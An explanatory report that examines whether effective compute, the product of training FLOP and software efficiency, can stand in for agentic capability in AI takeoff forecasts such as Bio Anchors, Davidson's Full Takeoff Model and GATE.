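# Effective compute as a measure of agentic capability in AI takeoff models

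## How takeoff models came to forecast automation from compute

Compute-centric takeoff models forecast the pace of AI automation from the amount of computation developers use to train AI systems. Their main variable is effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, adjusted for how well the algorithms use them. A forecaster uses assumptions about spending, chips and research to project how fast effective compute will grow, then estimates what share of human work AI could do at each level. The forecasts usually end at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment, and that they deserve the kind of adversarial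 checking that climate models get. It is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked.

### Training, compute and agents

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running it on data (for a language model, mostly text), measuring the error in its output, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this a vast number of times. The arithmetic involved is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the whole run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or system. Because the totals are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two OOMs larger than a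 run of 10²⁴. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs a year.

Compute can serve as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws. A network's loss, the error that training minimises, falls along a power law as developers add compute and data, so each doubling of the input cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented the pattern in 2020, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined it in 2022, and it has held across several orders of magnitude. But the pattern describes prediction error, and Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how loss or test scores relate to general intelligence.

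An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal over many steps instead of returning a single answer. In the usual design, a developer connects a language model to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model outputs an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next action. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, an uncorrected early mistake can spoil everything after it. Agentic capability is the ability to achieve a goal through many such steps, using tools and without human rescue.

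### Takeoff and the research feedback loop

In these models, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Tom Davidson made this measurable in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so some of a plumber's work counts.

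Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as driverless cars could mark the start of takeoff, while at 50% the economy might already have changed drastically. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labour, so he equates 20% with $10 trillion a year. Other writers use "takeoff" differently. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Davidson treats this period as secondary because he expects people to disagree more about the years before human-level AI.

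A feedback loop could make takeoff short. AI research is cognitive work, so AI that does part of it speeds up the arrival of better AI, which then does a larger part. In a 2023 post explaining Davidson's report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander starts with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of building a new system. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AGI could by definition do all of it.

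An example that Alexander quotes illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and its efficiency doubles every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that the easy discoveries run out, and by the time AGI arrives a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If training the AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months and running one copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the computers used for training could run about 100 million copies. Divided among that many workers, 4 million researcher-years comes to about two weeks, though the example's estimate is a more cautious one month.

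The arithmetic holds only if research can be divided cleanly among 100 million workers, and it may not be. Experiments have to run before anyone can learn from them, large training runs take months, and new chips need factories. When Alexander tried Davidson's model online, he found that the acceleration disappeared if he assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing or that the remaining bottlenecks dominate completely. He thought both assumptions were hard to reconcile with ordinary economic experience, though he granted that 100 million disembodied researchers would not be an ordinary situation.

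Even without those settings, the loop works gradually, with each system only somewhat better than the one before. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have long expected something more abrupt, in which a new kind of AI overtakes existing methods and makes calculations about their compute irrelevant. Davidson's framework leaves that case out because it assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current kinds of systems.

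### From the brain's speed to the length of tasks

The belief that computing power sets the pace of AI predates the current kind of AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec came to it in the early 1970s while programming computers to see in stereo, because his mainframe was far too slow for even that small part of what a nervous system does. His adviser John McCarthy held the orthodox view that existing machines were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how he first estimated the brain's computing power by counting its switching operations, which gave about 10¹² operations per second. In the 1980s he instead started from the retina, whose function was well understood. He estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ operations per second to match its detection of edges and motion, then scaled up to the whole brain. Scaling by number of neurons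 gave 10¹³ operations per second, and scaling by volume, which he later preferred, gave 10¹⁴. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing and estimated that a personal computer would reach that figure in about 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, reached a higher estimate by counting connections between neurons. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. His estimate is more than 100 times Moravec's. Errors of that kind didn't trouble Kurzweil because they have little effect on the forecast date, which is also true of all later models. He believed computing per dollar was then doubling every year, and at that rate a tenfold error about the brain moves the date by only 3.3 years.

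Both men were estimating how fast a computer must be to match a working brain. Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition", since a fast enough computer still needs the right software. He hoped to get that software largely by scanning brains and copying their design.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a mind rather than run one. Cotra (2020) released her Bio Anchors report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were still in flux. The report estimates how many FLOP in total it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows this number, so she used several biological reference points, or anchors. One is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. A far larger one is the computation that evolution went through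 to produce brains. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

The compute required falls over time as better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, while the compute a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a developer can afford the required compute by then. Cotra's median was around 2050, and two years later she moved her own estimate to about 2040.

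Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some of the research speeds up the growth of effective compute before AGI arrives. Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, but the loop and faster-growing budgets moved the median year for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also estimated how long takeoff would last, with a median of about three years.

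The research organisation Epoch AI followed in 2025 with GATE, which joined a forecast of this type to a fuller model of the economy that AI would automate. With median settings, GATE gives AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). *AI Futures Model* also introduced a new model that did not base its compute requirement on the brain, as earlier models had. The AI Futures Project judged that test results had become better evidence, so it set the requirement by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete.

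The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting from compute has done surprisingly well, since the dates Moravec and Kurzweil named decades ago still look reasonable beside those of their contemporaries. This only compares them with other people's guesses, because AGI has no agreed arrival date to check them against. The newer models have a more mixed record. According to a March 2026 essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Bio Anchors correctly predicted that larger training runs would produce the current boom, but its 2050s forecast is no longer plausible. Davidson's dates have aged similarly. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The structure of both models has survived, but the inputs moved their forecasts by ten years or more. Alexander worried that the builder of a model with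 dozens of adjustable inputs could, without any dishonesty, keep revising them until the result matches what people already believe.

### One number and two systems

Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model place every AI system, present or future, on what Alexander calls "a one-dimensional scale" of effective compute. In these models, a system with more effective compute is more capable, and a given amount is enough to automate a given share of tasks. This single-number assumption holds that effective compute determines a system's level on every capability that matters for automation.

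Two systems with equal effective compute might answer expert questions in medicine, law and physics equally well, yet only one might be able to finish a project that takes a week. That system can take over a job, while the other can only advise the person doing it. A takeoff model with a single capability number cannot represent this difference. Sarma and colleagues think this kind of split is a real possibility. A system might excel across many cognitive domains, and so meet an economic definition of AGI, without being able to pursue goals on its own.

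In a comment on Cotra's post, one reader defended the framework against the objection that data, not compute, limits AI. Anyone who believes data is scarce can assign more probability to very high compute requirements, and can replace the assumed fall in those requirements, about one OOM a decade, with a trend that reflects how fast data gathering is likely to improve. A defender of the single number could treat agency the same way, by raising the compute required for full automation if week-long projects are harder than expert questions.

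Raising the compute requirement to account for a missing skill works only if more compute eventually brings that skill and the forecaster has some idea how much more is needed. In a simple version of Davidson's calculation, in which AI doesn't help with research, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year, so each OOM added to the requirement delays automation by about two years. When he lets AI take over research tasks along the way, takeoff in his simulations lasts about two-fifths as long. But research consists largely of long projects with many dependent steps. If agentic capability lags, full automation needs more compute than the model assumes, and the AI labour that would have sped up compute growth also arrives later.

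## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, or E = C × S. C is the number of FLOP in the training run. S is the number of FLOP with a reference year's methods that one FLOP with current methods is worth. If a developer trains a system on 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the reference year's, E is 10²⁶. Because E is a product, its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) is the sum of the growth in C and S. If physical compute rises by 0.7 OOMs in a year and software efficiency by 0.5 OOMs, effective compute rises by 1.2 OOMs.

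C is a count that anyone with the developer's records could check, but researchers have to infer S from performance, as the part of the improvement that extra FLOP do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output left over after they account for labour and capital. An estimate of S made this way also includes every other influence on performance, even those that have little to do with algorithms.

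### FLOP of 2020 and FLOP of today

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures effective compute in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might count as ten. The unit rests on a thought experiment in which experts in 2020 receive a vast amount of compute and two to five years to learn how to use it. Davidson assumes that some amount would have let them train AGI, and his median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP. The largest training run available for comparison used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

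The AI Futures Model defines a system's effective compute as the training compute a developer would need to match the system's performance using today's training process. An older system can therefore have less effective compute than physical compute. For example, a system trained with 10²⁵ physical FLOP when software was a tenth as efficient as it is today has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP.

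If software has improved tenfold since 2020, a forecaster converts from Davidson's unit by dividing every figure by ten. The requirement for AGI and the size of current runs shrink by the same factor, so neither the ratio between them nor the forecast date changes. The conversion is valid only if the tenfold improvement applies to a run of 10³⁶ FLOP as well as to one of 10²⁴. If adding compute would have stopped improving models trained with 2020 methods somewhere between those sizes, no amount of compute would be enough to train an AGI with those methods, and the requirement has no value in Davidson's unit.

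### Estimating software efficiency

To estimate S, researchers pick a score and compare how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach it. The ratio of the older method's compute to the newer method's is the newer method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, a method that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that used to take 10²⁵ has a gain of ten.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early estimate of this kind, using the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the score. The training compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold by 2019. A harder target would have given a larger number. The calculated gain is extremely large for a capability that has only just become possible, because older methods would need an enormous amount of compute to match it. The paper therefore warns that the 44-fold figure may greatly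 understate progress in image classification.

The choice of score matters just as much when the scores measure different skills. Suppose a developer trains a system on 10²⁵ FLOP with a new method. The old method would need ten times the compute to predict text as well, but only twice the compute to do as well at tasks that take many steps with tools. The system's effective compute is then 10²⁶ FLOP by the text test and 2 × 10²⁵ by the tool test, and both figures are correct. An index that weighted the two tests equally on a logarithmic scale would give about 4.5 × 10²⁵, and one made up mostly of text questions would give close to 10²⁶. If the job to be automated needs tools, the text figure overstates the system's effective compute by a factor of five, or 0.7 OOMs.

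Current estimates mostly rely on broad indexes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one capability score for each of 179 models. It modeled the score as k × ln C + b, where C is compute, k is the effect of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To isolate k, it used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

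Dividing by k makes the result sensitive to the choice of model family. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues had no good explanation for the difference. They also tried other methods on the same results.

| How Ho and colleagues estimated it | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, highest-scoring models | 6× | 1–50× |
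| Main method, models with the most efficient software | 9× | 3–40× |
| Effect of compute taken from all models, highest-scoring models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Later models that reach similar scores with less compute | about 10× | 2–400× |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 20× | 7–40× |

Over three years, growth in S of 2.7× a year multiplies effective compute by about 20, and growth of 20× a year multiplies it by 8,000. Physical compute, C, has recently grown four- to sixfold a year, which multiplies effective compute by roughly 60 to 220 over the same period. The uncertainty about S is therefore larger than any reasonable disagreement about the recent growth of C.

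Other work doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveyed published estimates and found figures from 1.1× to 300× a year. It gives its author's personal guess as 10×, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2× and 50×. Some of the statistical models are weakened by assuming that every company has equally good software on a given date. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower one well-known estimate of the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

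Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates in which compute requirements halve every six to eight months. It argues that two are about the compute needed to train a model and the third is about the compute needed to run one.

### The condition for a single number

Suppose that a system trained on C FLOP with new methods does as well at task i as one trained on C × Sᵢ(C) FLOP with the reference methods. Its effective compute, measured on task i, is Eᵢ = C × Sᵢ(C). Tasks i and j give the same effective compute only if Sᵢ(C) = Sⱼ(C). For all tasks to give the same figure, the new methods must multiply effective compute by the same factor on every task.

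If better methods give the same gain on all tasks, each training run has a single effective compute figure, but the gain could still vary with the size of the run. Takeoff models project compute (C) and the gain from better methods (S) separately, then multiply them. This works only if S is also the same at every C.

Developers use many methods at once, and differences between the methods' gains can cancel. If one method is worth 10× compute on text and 2× on tools, and another is worth 2× on text and 10× on tools, a developer who adopts both may gain 20× on each. A developer who adopts only the first gains 10× on text but 2× on tools. Effective compute is a single number for every choice of methods only if each method gives the same gain on text as on tools.

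### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether efficiency gains from better algorithms stay constant as training runs grow. They trained small language models of at most 29 million parameters and scored them on text-prediction loss. They mainly compared the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, with the Transformer, which can look back at all the earlier words directly. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 and is now used in most language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

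The scaling laws explain the difference. In both designs, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the Transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every OOM, so a constant S cannot represent it.

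Most of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit the standard picture. Changes to the Transformer since 2017 had almost no effect on the exponent, and most gave less than a twofold gain. But going from the LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a total gain of 7.9×, well below the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

The results, extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023 (about 10²² FLOP), imply that software efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2012, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale. These were the Transformer and the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making models too large for their training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. On this account, most of what researchers have measured as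 software progress would not have appeared if training runs had stayed small.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The LSTM runs ended about five orders of magnitude below the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues apply the result. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction could move the 3,360-fold gain to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to a measured point. An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changing exponents contributed negligibly, but it relied on historical models, where bigger runs and better methods arrived together and are hard to separate. Controlled experiments avoid that difficulty, but they were run at a tiny scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence against a simple product conclusive.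 That is too strong for the size of the total gain, but it is fair as a claim that the simple product fails, because the rise from 7.9× to 29× needs no extrapolation to 2023 and one clear exception is enough to break the condition.

The same paper illustrates the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula, which in the notation used here is E = C × min(S, C), with both quantities in suitable units. Under this formula, better methods raise capability only until S reaches C, and any further invention has no effect until someone builds a larger training run. The paper also suggests that the causation might partly run the other way. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and they might have found other methods if compute had been fixed.

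Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference year also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs for each word. The software efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson measures effective compute relative to the methods of 2020, which already include the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM adds nothing to it. A forecaster who takes the growth rate of S from a study with an older baseline will therefore project effective compute to rise too fast.

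### Gains that depend on the task

All of these experiments scored models on text prediction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that nobody has a comparable curve for how well finished systems perform tasks. The largest recent gains probably came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and the developer strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires the model to succeed occasionally, so Forethought expects it to work better in larger models, though it has no conclusive evidence.

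Better data probably breaks the condition more often than better network designs do. Epoch AI's essay suggests that data may account for most software progress. AI companies have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tries to separate the two sources of progress by comparing the change in model design from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 with the change from a 2019 collection of web pages to a far larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. On what the paper calls a naive reading, the result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data.

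Data chosen for particular tasks should help those tasks most. A large set of solved programming problems may raise scores on a programming test as much as a large increase in compute would, while adding almost nothing to scores on a test of medical knowledge. If data is the main source of software progress, unequal gains across tasks are normal, and S depends heavily on which data companies chose to collect. Davidson's model has no separate input for data or practice environments, an omission that Open Philanthropy's report lists among its limitations.

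### Counting tools, scaffolding and post-training

Some improvements to a model come after its main training run and use little compute by comparison. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good work, connect it to tools, or improve its scaffolding, the software that links an agent's model to those tools. These changes are especially important for agents, and forecasters have handled them in two ways.

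Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools, into equivalent increases in training compute in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). If a tool raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the tool counts as a gain of five. Gundlach and colleagues trace the idea of compute-equivalent gains to this paper. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner counted compute and algorithmic efficiency in orders of magnitude. He classed other improvements separately from these as "unhobbling", the removal of limits that prevent a model from using abilities it already has.

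The broad convention is still in use. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines software as every source of AI progress other than additional compute, including data, fine-tuning, scaffolding and techniques that let models think longer before answering. It estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly 10× a year under this definition.

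Each convention has a drawback. Suppose a model is trained on 10²⁵ FLOP with reference methods, and scaffolding is worth 5× on tool use and nothing on text prediction. Under the broad convention, the system's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when measured on tool use and 10²⁵ FLOP when measured on text prediction, so no single number describes it. Under Aschenbrenner's convention, effective compute stays at 10²⁵ FLOP but no longer determines how well the system works as an agent, so the forecaster needs a second trend for unhobbling. A shortfall in agentic capability would appear as slow growth of S under the broad convention and as missing unhobbling under Aschenbrenner's.

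The broad convention can also become circular. If a forecaster infers S from scores on agentic tasks, effective compute will predict agentic capability perfectly because those scores determined S. To test the relationship, the forecaster has to estimate S from one set of tasks or systems and check its predictions on another.

### Strict, average and frontier-only versions

Davidson's slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list as one of its limitations that it equates capability with training compute times algorithm quality. This single-number assumption can mean at least three things.

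On the strictest interpretation, two systems with equal effective compute are equally good at everything, and a system with more is at least as good at every task. This would be false if one system were reliably better than another at one task and reliably worse at a different one, which can be tested without measuring effective compute. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. They call this only weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. But the strict interpretation rules out specialisation of any kind, and hardly anyone who builds takeoff models would defend it.

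On the average version, two systems with equal effective compute may differ at a given task, but the differences cancel out over many systems. A few odd results therefore don't count against it. Evidence against it would be a pattern in which something known about a system's training predicts whether the system will do better or worse than its effective compute suggests. For example, if models with a lot of practice at using tools were consistently better agents than other models with the same effective compute, the average version would be false for agentic capability.

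The frontier-only version applies only to the best system available at each date. In this version, skills rise together as the leading laboratories develop successive systems, so the leading system's effective compute predicts its agentic capability. Other systems with the same effective compute can be far better or worse. A break in this pattern would refute the frontier-only version, for example if effective compute and scores on exam-style questions kept rising for several generations of leading systems while the length of the projects they could finish stayed the same.

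A date forecast needs just the frontier-only version to hold, because it predicts when some system will first be able to do a given share of human work, and that system will almost certainly be at the frontier. A small model trained only on chess problems might badly violate the average version without changing the forecast date.

Effective compute can still be used for forecasting when new methods improve some skills more than others. Suppose that in each generation the laboratories use 10× the physical compute and find methods worth another 10× on text and 2× on tool use. Effective compute then rises by 2 OOMs per generation when measured on text and by 1.3 when measured on tool use. A forecaster who knows only the text figure can multiply it by 0.65 to predict the tool-use figure, as long as the laboratories keep the same mix of physical compute and new methods.

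If physical compute stops growing while the methods keep improving at the same rate, the text measure rises by 1 OOM per generation and the tool measure by 0.3. The forecaster's rule predicts 0.65 for the tool measure, more than twice the true figure. Forethought models a similar future, in which AI has automated AI research and compute stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. The frontier-only version depends on a mix of compute and software that takeoff could change.

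## How the Full Takeoff Model and GATE turn effective compute into automated work

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model runs in small time steps. In each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. AI labour then adds to research and economic output, which determine how much effective compute the largest run can use in the next step. Epoch AI's GATE has a similar loop but models investment in more detail. Neither model has a variable for agentic capability, so forecasters have to express their beliefs about agency through the rule that converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do.

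### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The largest training run's effective compute is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times the dollars spent on the run. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calculates that spending as the world's total spending on AI computation times the fraction that goes to the largest run. The fraction matters because a developer can raise it quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

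A fixed rule then converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate. Automating 100% of cognitive tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the AGI requirement, and Davidson puts the requirement for 20% at 10³² FLOP. The ratio between the two is called the effective FLOP gap, and here it is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. The model's code places the points for other shares at fixed multiples of the gap and joins the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

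| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Distance below the AGI requirement | Best-guess effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | 0.57 × gap | 5 × 10³³ |
| 20% | 1 × gap | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.21 × gap | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | 1.36 × gap | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 0% | 1.5 × gap | 10³⁰ |

By this rule, a system trained on 10³⁴ effective FLOP can perform about 56% of tasks. Automating those tasks also requires enough computers to run a copy of the system for every worker it replaces.

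Once AI has automated a share x of tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. If AI at least matches the old human output on its tasks, total output rises by that factor. More copies raise output further, until the amount of work people can do on the remaining tasks limits it. Output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x) to the power 1 − 1/ρ, where ρ is a negative number that describes how poorly extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the power 3. At 56% automation, output rises between 2.3-fold and about 12-fold.

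Davidson applies the same formula to research on software and on chips. He adds tasks that only physical equipment can do or, in software research, tasks that only computers running experiments can do. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

The research then improves the hardware and software available for the next training run. Davidson fitted this relationship to historical data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research came with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Higher economic output also increases spending on computation.

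Davidson also assumes that investment grows faster once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments "wake up" to its value. The largest training run's share of the world's AI computation then triples every year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on computation doubles about every three years. The labour going into hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of 4%.

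### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

The gap affects the length of takeoff more than any other parameter except the AGI requirement. Davidson considers a gap of one to eight OOMs plausible. His full document, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |
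| Differences between domains in the compute AI needs | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with compute within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Long-horizon training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2–3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The upper limit on the gap follows from the size of existing training runs. The largest in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 OOMs short of 10³⁶. Davidson thought that a system trained on 10²⁷ effective FLOP still couldn't perform even 20% of tasks, so the gap could be at most nine OOMs.

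He estimated the effect of differences between domains from extrapolations of how successive GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. In those extrapolations, the first benchmark passed 90% four or five OOMs before the last. He cut this to three because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute, then added two because real jobs vary more than tests that researchers chose to be moderately hard. Within one domain, he judged by feel that two more improvements as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each about 2.5 OOMs, would take AI from a fifth of language tasks to all of them. The estimate from Go was lower, at one to three OOMs, because about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and DeepMind's AlphaGo gained 300 to 700 points with each doubling of training compute, which means four to nine doublings would close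 the gap.

The biological evidence also points to a small gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points, so Davidson calculated that a tenfold larger brain would add about 110, enough to go from 45 to 155. Training a tenfold larger AI model takes about a hundred times the compute, a gap of two OOMs. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI's strengths may be so uneven that it automates a fifth of work while remaining weak at the rest.

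Very little of this evidence measures how much compute a system needs to act as an agent. Rats, chimpanzees and people all pursue goals over long periods, so comparing their brains shows only what a larger brain adds to an animal that can already do so. The language benchmarks mostly have short questions. The only comparison that includes an agent is between AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, and GPT-1. Both had somewhat over 100 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 only 10¹⁹. Davidson takes this to mean that training might need four more OOMs of compute if some jobs require systems trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is weak evidence, since AlphaStar learned from much noisier feedback and by competing against a league of other versions of itself. Horizon length, meaning how long a model must "think"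 per training data point, also bears on long tasks, but Davidson gave it little weight because he wasn't sure the concept was useful.

### From eight years to three

Dividing the gap by the growth rate of effective compute gives a first estimate of how long takeoff lasts. In Davidson's toy model, in which nobody uses AI for research, effective compute initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Growth slows to 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so a gap of four OOMs takes about eight years to cross.

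In the full model with best-guess inputs, modeling human investment more carefully lengthens takeoff to about 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research and output then shortens it to five. Davidson's estimate of three years comes from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs, with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Some draws combine a low AGI requirement with a gap so wide that AI would already be automating a noticeable part of the economy. Davidson discards these, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and takeoff to about four years. The estimate then falls to three years because AI research may be easier to automate than the average job, so that AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins.

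The spread in takeoff length matters more than the median, since takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. For AI research tasks alone, the median is 4.3 years because the count starts earlier, when AI can do the first 20% of those tasks.

Davidson's growth assumptions now look low, so updated inputs bring the model's AGI date forward. He assumed software efficiency would double every 2.5 years, or grow 1.3× a year, before any increase in research spending, and called this conservative. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is sixfold a year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, he expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year once AI could do 20% of tasks. Forethought's estimate of recent growth, about tenfold a year, already exceeds that. At that rate, one OOM a year,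 a gap of four OOMs takes four years to cross even if AI does no research, half as long as in the toy model.

Faster growth doesn't show whether the gap is right, and the gap is hard to check because nobody knows where current systems are on Davidson's scale. If effective compute started at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2022 and grew tenfold a year, it would reach 3 × 10²⁸ by mid-2026, too little for any automation under the best-guess rule. If physical compute instead grew four- to sixfold a year and software efficiency grew sixfold, it would reach between 10³⁰ and 5 × 10³⁰. The upper figure is just about the 6% "wake-up" point. The same systems could therefore confirm or contradict the rule, depending on which estimate of software efficiency a forecaster accepts.

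Davidson also reran the analysis with a median AGI requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. That gave a median AGI date in late 2033 and a takeoff of 1.7 years.

### Where agency enters the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that adapting the AI and the surrounding work would be profitable, and that organisations could finish the changes within a year if they made it a priority. An assistant that drafts good code but needs an engineer to correct it every ten minutes may fail this test, because the supervision can cost more than the drafts are worth. Weak agentic capability therefore lowers the share of tasks that AI can readily perform. But Davidson guessed the share at each level of compute, so his estimates don't establish how much compute agentic capability requires.

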